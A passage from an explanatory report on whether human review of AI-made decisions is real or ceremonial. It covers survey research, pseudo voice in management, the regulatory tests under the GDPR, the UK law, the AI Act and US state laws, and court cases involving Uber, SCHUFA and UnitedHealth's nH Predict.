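Respondents said how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automated tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a human's version and 20% an AI's. For documentation, the figures were 85% and 67%. Respondents were judging imagined cases, and they always answered the question about the human version first. The question about AI also referred specifically to an explanation from a human. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on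 the effect of AI authorship.

Respondents wanted a person who understood the AI-written code, but few rejected such code on principle. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output." About 42% looked for evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32% checked for an explicit statement of ownership.

A developer's statement that he takes responsibility for code is much weaker than evidence that he does. He can tick a box to say he stands behind code he has never read. He then takes the blame if it fails, and the colleague reviewing it may be less careful without good reason. If he can explain the change and show how he tested it, she has a basis for her trust.

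Trust between colleagues may also suffer. Of the 195 respondents who gave usable answers about communication, 54 described their feedback on AI-written code as blunter or less like teaching. A reviewer might understandably stop writing long, patient comments if she suspects that the author will just paste them into a chatbot. But some junior developers who wrote their code with care will lose that teaching too.

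We can learn more from the survey about trust in code and the people who write it than about trust in managers, and He and colleagues didn't measure trust at all. We can therefore only infer how reviewers at that company saw their employer. It counted merged pull requests while their load doubled, so they would have had some reason to conclude that it valued merging more than reviewing.

### When the decision is about the employee

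Suppose the insurer also uses AI to rate its own staff, and the system recommends dismissing one claims reviewer for being slow. She was slow because she had been reading the difficult files, but the system doesn't take that into account. A manager has to sign every dismissal. Whether his review is real depends on whether he can find out about the files and keep her on. Ride-hailing drivers have fought over the same issue in court.

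The claims reviewer will care how her manager reaches the decision as well as what he decides. Psychologists call the fairness of the process procedural justice and the fairness of the outcome distributive justice. Organisational justice theory, which Rahman and colleagues use to interpret their survey, adds interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (adequate explanation). A manager could be polite to the claims reviewer and explain her score in detail, and the procedure would still be unfair if nothing she told him could change the score.

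One of the best-established findings in this field is that people feel more fairly treated when they can give their views, which researchers call *voice*. Voice also tends to increase trust and make people more willing to accept a policy. That gives an employer two reasons to ask employees what they think. The manager may want to learn something, such as why the claims reviewer was slow, or he may only want her to feel heard, which doesn't require him to listen.

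### Asking for views that nobody will use

Researchers call it *pseudo voice* when a manager invites employees' views without intending to consider them. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) tested its effects at a multi-site Dutch healthcare organisation. They invited 325 employees to fill in a survey, and 137 did. On seven-point scales, the employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team.

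De Vries and colleagues defined pseudo voice as an opportunity to speak combined with a manager who ignores what people say. Their survey didn't ask about pseudo voice directly, but they found that this combination was associated with less speaking up. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The researchers suggest that people who feel deceived but don't dare confront the manager take it out on each other.

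The study's figures suggest that asking employees for their views does less good the more their manager ignores the answers. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that offering a voice can backfire. On average, employees with more opportunity to speak up did so more, which was associated with less conflict. The benefit shrank as disregard increased and was no longer detectable above about 2.5 on the seven-point scale. This doesn't show that a sham consultation is worse than none. Few employees reported much disregard (the average was 2.1), so the data provide little evidence about the worst managers.

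A survey taken at one moment also can't establish cause and effect. For example, people in a quarrelsome team may become quieter and think less of their manager for reasons unrelated to consultation.

De Vries and colleagues also surveyed managers, and the 14 who replied admitted to disregarding input slightly more than employees thought they did. The researchers infer that employees did not notice some of the pseudo voice. This is tentative with so few managers, but it fits their broader argument that the harm comes from employees perceiving the deception. A manager who hides it well may get the benefits of consultation for a while.

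### From pseudo voice to AI review

The claim that ceremonial review of AI decisions has similar effects is an inference, because nobody seems to have directly compared employees' trust in their employer when a manager really reviews the AI's decisions with their trust when he only signs them. The fairness experiment that tested both human oversight and the ability to contest a decision is somewhat relevant, but it didn't vary whether the oversight was real.

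Ceremonial review also differs from pseudo voice in a way that could matter. In pseudo voice, a manager asks for the employee's opinion, whereas an employee whose manager signs off on an AI's recommendation may never be asked anything. The closest parallel is a meeting where the claims reviewer explains herself to a manager who is going to sign the dismissal anyway.

Pseudo voice is also insincere by definition, while a manager who conducts a ceremonial review may simply lack the power to change the result. If he tells the claims reviewer that he can't change her score, she may go on trusting him and blame the insurer. If he takes notes for an hour and then signs what he always meant to sign, she has reason to distrust both him and the insurer. Her opinion of the software could be the same in either case, and she may even believe that it rates most of her colleagues correctly.

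Employees should find a ceremonial review easier to detect than customers do, because they can compare cases with colleagues. A customer who knows only of her own wrong denial can be only about 70% sure that her reviewer is the hurried kind. Suppose the insurer's managers catch errors at the same rates as its claims reviewers, 60% if careful and 5% if hurried, and that the two kinds are equally common. If an employee knows that the same manager let three wrong recommendations stand, her own and two colleagues', the chance that he is the hurried kind is 0.95³ ÷ (0.95³ + 0.40³), or about 93%.

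That is probably too high, because people complain about the mistakes their manager let stand and seldom hear about the ones he fixed. A careful manager could get a bad reputation this way. But the general point holds, and De Vries and colleagues similarly predict that pseudo voice may work for a single decision but not for repeated ones. If that carries over, employees will see through a ceremonial review of their weekly shifts fairly quickly. Rejected job applicants are in much the same position as customers, because they deal with the company once and don't know each other.

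Employees who decide that the review is a formality have little reason to keep explaining themselves. The claims reviewer won't mention the difficult files next time, and neither will colleagues who have heard her story. A new manager willing to correct the AI then lacks the information to do it.

De Vries and colleagues advise managers to ask for employees' views only if they intend to consider them, and to show employees how they used the answers. In an AI-assisted dismissal, the manager could write to the employee explaining which of her points he checked, what he found and whether it changed the recommendation. He will struggle to write that letter if he hasn't read her reply, unless he asks the AI to draft it.

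## What must a human review include to satisfy regulators?

A manager who signs a dismissal without reading the employee's reply may lose the employee's trust. In the EU, he may also put the company in breach of data protection law, because a decision with only a token human check counts as fully automated. Regulators have therefore spelled out what they expect of a reviewer. No survey measures how much regulators trust human review, so the best way to judge their trust is to look at what proof they require.

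### When a token review counts as none

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

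The rules are stricter for health data. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. The ban doesn't apply to a European health insurer whose staff really decide each claim, but it does apply to one whose reviewer is a formality. That insurer has probably never asked its customers for explicit consent, so it could be making 1,000 unlawful decisions a week while believing that its reviewer keeps it within the law.

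The GDPR doesn't define when a decision is "solely" automated. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines that clarify this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an article by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

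Authority corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, while competence and data correspond to what they call epistemic access. The passage doesn't mention the reviewer's self-control or intentions. However, one example in the guidelines depends on results. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decisions still count as solely automated.

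The quoted passage doesn't specify how much influence a reviewer must have for a decision not to count as solely automated. The hurried claims reviewer changes five of 1,000 results a week. One could argue that all 1,000 decisions are solely automated because her review is a routine, that only the 995 she left alone are, or that none are because she could have changed any of them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, and to make it easier for them to rely on a contract. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so organisations would still have to know whether their human reviews were real. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, still described Article 22 as the restriction in force in mid-October 2026.

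### Spanish and Dutch questions

The AEPD breaks the 2018 test into questions that an insurer could ask about its own claims department. Some concern the reviewer's formal power. For example, a prison officer who must carry out a judge's parole decision can't change the decision or the algorithm's prediction behind it, so the officer's involvement doesn't count. Others concern the reviewer's training. Someone who checks an automated diagnosis should be a specialist in the relevant field, and may need to learn how the system behaves in practice.

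The AEPD then asks about independence, which the guidelines' short passage doesn't mention. An employer may discourage reviewers from questioning a system because it has invested in it, limit how many decisions they can dispute, or leave them worse off for disputing one. The last of these applies to the claims reviewer who has to write a ten-minute justification for every override, in time she doesn't have.

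The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the profiles a computer assigned to unemployed people. It also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients when their reported income didn't match tax records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Staff could stop a notice in theory, so asking only about their formal authority would not have revealed the problem.

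Finally, the AEPD asks whether reviewers can step in before the decision takes effect, and whether they have the necessary information, suitable software and enough time. The information may include facts that the system never considered and how its input data was collected. As an example of too little time, the AEPD describes a person who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That person would have to read 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD says would not generally be feasible.

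The same kind of calculation shows that reviewers of the claims queue have too little time. If a claim file averages ten pages, a reviewer with 400 claims in an eight-hour shift has to read more than eight pages a minute and also decide each claim. The AEPD sets no maximum, so the insurer could argue that most files need only a glance, but it would then need a way to identify those files.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) before publishing its final guidance that July. The draft equates a decision based solely on automated processing with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final guidance, confirms that a decision with meaningful intervention falls outside Article 22. An organisation therefore benefits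 considerably if it can show that its reviews are real.

The Dutch guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the questions cover whether reviewers consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, whether the screen counteracts automation bias, and whether the workload is manageable. Organisations should also monitor their reviews with measures such as override rates.

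The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the guidance as practical help, although Digital Policy Alert writes as if it made all of this mandatory. An insurer that doesn't track its override rate hasn't broken the law for that reason alone. A high override rate also doesn't by itself show that review is careful, since a reviewer who reverses claim decisions at random can have one.

### Does the review have to improve anything?

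The EDPS goes further than the national authorities in its 2025 report. It judges whether oversight is "effective" by its outcomes, and it defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer could pass every part of the 2018 test and still not meet either standard.

In the German savings-bank experiment, for example, the bankers had the final say and often departed from the AI's recommendations, so their involvement was surely meaningful under the 2018 guidelines. But their own recommendations were no more accurate than the AI's, so their involvement probably wasn't meaningful under the EDPS's definition.

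The EDPS says that its report offers no legal interpretation, so an insurer can't treat these definitions as rules. A legal rule based on them would also be awkward to apply, because whether a decision counted as solely automated would depend on the reviewer's results across hundreds of other claims. Nobody could know those results on the day the customer's letter went out.

Its warnings about relying on a reviewer's formal powers are easier to use. It cites a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some of them received recommendations from an AI, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A claims examiner with full authority to pay might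 similarly use that authority to protect the insurer.

The EDPS says that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself, and design their oversight accordingly. Many organisations instead treat a system as mere decision support because a person makes the final decision.

It also calls for regular outside audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, whether they should form a view before seeing its output, and whether the workplace encourages them to challenge it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the prison officials in Catalonia, that figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the review was real. Tests of the oversight itself would come closer to settling that,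 and the EDPS relays a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that organisations should run such tests and disclose the results. The 2026 EDPS checklist is less demanding, calling for oversight that is clearly defined and properly documented.

### The British draft

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation may now leave many significant decisions to a machine if it informs people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention.

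The change removes one motive for ceremonial review. A British online lender that wants software to decide by itself can usually say so and provide the safeguards. A health insurer has more reason to claim that a person decides, because stricter conditions still apply to health data. To let software decide by itself, the insurer needs the customer's explicit consent. Without consent, it must meet a substantial public interest condition, and the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

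The new law also defines what the GDPR left open. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what that means in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

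- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. Organisations should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

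This settles part of the uncertainty in the 2018 guidelines. The insurer has to show that the hurried reviewer was meaningfully involved in each of the 995 claims she left unchanged, and it can't use the five she changed as evidence of that.

The ICO's guidance doesn't settle how well a reviewer has to review AI decisions. Taken literally, its phrase "actual impact on the outcome" would exclude a careful reviewer who leaves a correct denial alone. The ICO presumably means that she could have changed the decision, and would have if she had good reason to. But it doesn't indicate how likely that has to be.

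One of its examples is more lenient than the list. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the manager looked only at the system's records, they couldn't have discovered that the clock was wrong or that the employee had permission to come in late. They would be in the same position as the claims reviewer who reads only the AI's summary.

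The draft also limits what counts as a decision by the system. Software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as one rejecting a type of payment card, isn't making a decision of its own. A UK insurer might use this to defend a tool like Cigna's PxDx, by arguing that the experts who drew up its list of diagnoses had made the decision. The weak point in that argument is that the experts never saw the patient's file, and the ICO treats an evaluation of personal information as a decision.

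The draft isn't final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in summer 2026, but the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gives winter 2026. In November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still called the ICO's guidance on automated decisions forthcoming. The ICO (2026) also announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September, with the same regulatory functions.

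A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they don't have to do with the guidance. The ICO says the guidance will inform the code, so an insurer that ignores the five criteria because they are only a draft is taking a risk.

### What companies tell the ICO

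The ICO has reason to ask for more than a company's own account of its checks. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and nobody tested whether the checks caught anything.

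The ICO found worse results when it looked more closely at recruitment, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Many employers said that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found signs that the software was often deciding without meaningful human involvement. This doesn't contradict the survey, which covered AI of every kind, because recruitment may be worse than other fields. Together, the findings suggest that a regulator doesn't learn much from a company's statement that people check its AI.

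Ceremonial review can also make automated decisions seem less common than they are. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO points out that many organisations classify their systems as decision support. If the human review in some of those systems is ceremonial, the true figures are higher, and some organisations are making automated decisions without providing the required safeguards.

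### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires companies that develop systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

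Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system works and keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

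The annex covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention handling private insurance claims, so Article 14 may not apply to the insurer's claims system. It would apply to the system that rated the insurer's claims reviewer as slow and recommended dismissing her, because the annex also covers AI that evaluates workers or informs decisions to dismiss them.

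Both articles are mainly about making oversight possible. A developer can provide a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. The insurer can then appoint a trained examiner with full authority. Neither article sets a catch rate or requires the insurer to measure one. Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and one could argue that only a test with real users shows this. The Act's wording leaves room for either checklists or experiments, the choice that Langer, Lazar and Baum described.

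A developer can meet Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, but the evidence on vigilance and time pressure gives little reason to think that reviewers who read it will catch many more errors. The EDPS mentions research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. That sounds more promising, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require such training.

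The Act requires an actual check in one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Even this rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the people checking.

Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The law firm DLA Piper says the difficult part for companies is turning the legal concepts into a process that people can carry out, show evidence of and improve.

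### Drivers and couriers

*Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the Platform Work Directive, the GDPR and the AI Act as EU laws that mandate human oversight. The directive protects people who find work through apps, such as ride-hailing drivers and couriers, whose accounts an algorithm might otherwise suddenly suspend. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Directives work mainly through national laws, so what a driver can demand from a company will depend on the country and whether it has met the deadline.

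The directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. That requirement alone wouldn't stop a manager from approving a list of suspensions each morning. But the directive also requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's articles on oversight give reviewers such explicit protection. Under the directive, the independence that the AEPD asks about rests on a legal right instead of an assurance from the employer.

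Workers can also ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. Such a reply is harder for a token reviewer to produce than a signature. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. This comes closer to a test of results than anything in Article 22, though it covers the effects of the decisions rather than how well reviewers catch errors.

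### California and Arizona

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules vary by state. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

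California's definition is close to the 2018 European test, with one useful difference. Under the European test, the reviewer should "consider" the relevant data, while California requires her to analyse both the output and the other information. An examiner who only opened a file might claim to have considered it, but she would struggle to claim that she had analysed it. California's definition doesn't cover her workload or whether her employer punishes her for disagreeing.

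Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If a decision has no human involvement, they must tell people about the technology in advance, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how it was used. The list of significant decisions includes providing or denying healthcare services but doesn't name insurance, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a refusal to pay for an operation. In September 2026, California also passed a law on employers letting AI alone decide dismissals.

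Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including an AI. Doctors who sign denials in batches, as ProPublica described at Cigna, would have trouble meeting that standard.

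Arizona's test is narrower and more specific than the European ones. It requires an insurer's medical director to review every relevant denial, but not decisions to pay. It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to show how often their medical directors disagree with the software.

### One denial under different tests

Suppose the insurer's AI mistakes a reconstructive operation for a cosmetic one and recommends denial. The reviewer is an experienced claims examiner, not a doctor, and she has full authority to pay. Her screen shows the recommendation and a short summary, with the surgeon's letter one click away. She spends 40 seconds on the claim, doesn't open the letter and confirms the denial, which goes out the next morning. If each test applied to this insurer, the results would probably look like this:

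| Test | Does the review pass? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines of 2018 | Probably not | She had authority and competence but didn't consider all the relevant data |
| Spanish and Dutch guidance | Probably not | Her workload left no time to read the file |
| British draft of 2026 | Probably not | She acted before the decision took effect but ignored the surgeon's letter |
| EDPS definition of effective oversight | Unclear | One case can't show whether her reviews improve results |
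| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Possibly | She had training, authority and a working override, though perhaps too little support |
| Californian regulations | Probably not | She didn't analyse the other relevant information |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | No | She isn't a medical director |

This review is so poor that it fails most of the tests. The results would differ more if the insurer improved it. If the examiner had six minutes and read the surgeon's letter, she would probably pass every test that depends on her own conduct except Arizona's. There, the denial is unlawful until a medical director has reviewed it, even if the examiner is better than the director at spotting this particular mistake.

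Suppose a medical director spends six minutes reading each file and writes a sensible note on it, but catches only 5% of the wrong denials because he learned the job in a department that wrongly refused the same operations. He would probably pass every test except the EDPS's, which isn't binding. A regulator who inspected his qualifications, workload and notes would find nothing wrong. Judging by the proof they demand, most regulators would trust a review based on the reviewer's powers and working conditions, without knowing how many errors the reviewer catches.

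The tests also differ on which claims need a reviewer. Under Arizona's law, an insurer can send only the 200 proposed denials to a medical director and let software pay the other 800 claims. In the UK, the ICO lists both providing and denying insurance among the things that may affect a person significantly. The 800 payments could therefore be solely automated decisions based on health data, which need their own legal justification.

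A supervisor who checks 50 of the 1,000 claims at random fails the British test for the other 950. The EDPS, by contrast, accepts that checking everything may be impractical in high-volume work. But it warns that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and leaves people outside the sample without a remedy. It suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That might catch more errors than a rushed look at every file, but the unchecked claims still wouldn't be human decisions.

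If an insurer offers human review only on appeal, European law treats the original denial as solely automated, however good the appeal process is. The ICO's draft gives a similar example of a bank that looks at an individual case only when the customer challenges the result. California is more lenient and lets a business avoid offering an opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the decision. A customer who is too ill to write an appeal gets no human review in either place, but only European law requires the insurer to have a separate legal basis for automating the decision.

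## How have courts and enforcers judged reviews said to be human?

A well-documented review that catches almost no errors could satisfy most regulators on paper. But if someone disputes the review in court, the company may have to show what its reviewers did. Uber could not show this in the best-known European case.

### Uber's team in Kraków

Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that a machine had made the decision and that this breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that a specialised team had investigated the software's alerts, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

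In March 2021, the district court relied on Uber's explanation in finding that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The drivers' representatives objected that the court's rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, "unduly" put the burden of proof on workers, Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reported.

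The value of requiring two people to agree before deactivating a driver depends on how well they spot false alerts and whether they judge independently. Suppose each recognises 60% of false alerts and they judge independently. Both will miss only 16% (0.40 × 0.40), so few honest drivers lose their accounts. If each recognises only 5%, about 90% of false alerts end in deactivation. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the rule adds nothing. Uber could have described its procedure in the same words in all three situations.

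In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it gave no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to deactivate them permanently. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". This meant that the decisions were solely automated, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court explain.

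The missing conversations probably mattered because a fraud alert comes from data the software already has. A driver may be able to explain an odd trip, but an employee who looks only at that data is like the claims reviewer who reads only the AI's summary.

The court found only that Uber hadn't proved its Kraków staff were careful, not that they were careless. A company whose reviewers are careful could therefore lose if it keeps poor records, while extensive records might let it win even if they are careless. This gives companies a stronger reason to document their reviews than to improve them.

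The drivers won a court order requiring Uber to give them information about the automated decisions, but Uber failed to comply fully for two drivers. By October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, and the judge called the failure "serious" (WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023)).

The Court of Appeal issued two other judgments on the same day, one about Uber and one about Ola. The drivers in these cases wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated their probability of fraud. They largely won, but the quality of a human review was at issue mainly in the deactivation case.

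### When the score is the decision

A reviewer's work can also carry little legal weight because she follows the machine so closely. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the score and a lender decided whether to grant the loan, so the lender's decision naturally seemed to be the only one.

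The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling, to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The agency can therefore fall under Article 22 even though it never approves or refuses a loan. The court reasoned that people would otherwise be less protected, because the lender generally can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

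The EU judges relied on the referring German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to that court, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges did not examine what any loan officer had read or how long she had spent. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference where the humans were following the scores. The case then went back to the German court, which still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed such scoring.

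Suppose the insurer in the claims queue buys its recommendations from an outside software company. Of the 200 denials the software proposes each week, 40 are wrong. The hurried reviewer reverses two of them, so 99% of the proposed denials stand. That looks very much like "almost all cases", so the software company's recommendations could count as decisions. The careful reviewer reverses 24 wrong denials and about three correct ones, so about 86% stand. The judgment sets no percentage, so it's unclear whether she also draws strongly on the software.

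The percentage of proposed denials that a reviewer upholds would be a poor test of whether the review was real, because even a perfect reviewer would uphold 99% if only two of 200 were wrong.

"Draws strongly" can also refer to the reviewer's reasons. On this reading, if she studies the surgeon's letter and reaches the same conclusion as the software, she isn't drawing strongly on the software, however often she and the software agree. This seems the better reading, but the insurer would need evidence of what she read and why she agreed. A high rate of agreement should at least prompt a court to ask for that evidence.

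### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The main American case, against the health insurer UnitedHealth, is still undecided. UnitedHealth offers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public insurance for older people. In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued the company over nH Predict, a tool that estimates, among other things, how much time a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. According to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, they allege that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care.

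UnitedHealth denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that manages this care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says only these physicians deny coverage on medical grounds, after looking at each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict.

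UnitedHealth acknowledges that care coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the date for checking whether a patient still needs the facility, although it says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. The tool could therefore influence which patients reach a physician, and when, even if the physician never sees its estimate. It is for the court to decide whether that happened and whether it would break any promise to patients.

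In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the judge could consider whether the company had done so without deciding whether any patient deserved more care. DLA Piper (2025) argues that the ruling makes possible other lawsuits that challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract.

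So the case depends on what the insurer promised. A promise that physicians will make decisions is stronger than one that a person will look at every claim, but it doesn't specify how much thought a decision requires. A physician who signs a denial in a second has arguably made the decision in a formal sense, though the patients would say this isn't what they paid for.

The plaintiffs also have to find out what the physicians did. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued an *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* that determined much of what UnitedHealth must show the plaintiffs.

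| What the plaintiffs wanted | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Policies and staff training for nursing-facility claims | UnitedHealth must hand these over from January 2017, before it began using nH Predict |
| How nH Predict works and whether its makers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | It must hand these documents over |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | It may withhold these |
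| Staff evaluations, pay and disciplinary records | It must hand these over for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, but not for all naviHealth staff |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | It must hand these over, with the members' names |
| Savings it expected on this care when it bought naviHealth | It must hand these documents over |

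These documents could show whether staff had the independence that regulators ask about. If naviHealth judged its care coordinators by how closely they kept to the tool's estimates, they would have had less freedom to use their clinical judgement than the company says. If it didn't, the documents would support UnitedHealth's account.

UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce figures on how many notices ending coverage it issued. Combined with the number of cases each physician handled, these could give a rough estimate of the average time available per case. An average wouldn't prove that a physician skipped a particular file, but it could make it hard to believe that physicians reviewed each case individually.

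The order cites a US Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of who made the decisions. naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as software, and strict physicians could also have raised the denial rate.

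The court hasn't found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, and its order expressly leaves that question for later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

The two sides also disagree about what a missing review is worth. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, the patients say members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review they had paid for. If a court accepted this, even a patient whose denial was medically correct could have lost money. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company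 has filed with a regulator. The patients argue that UnitedHealth raised this defence too late.

### Who has to prove what

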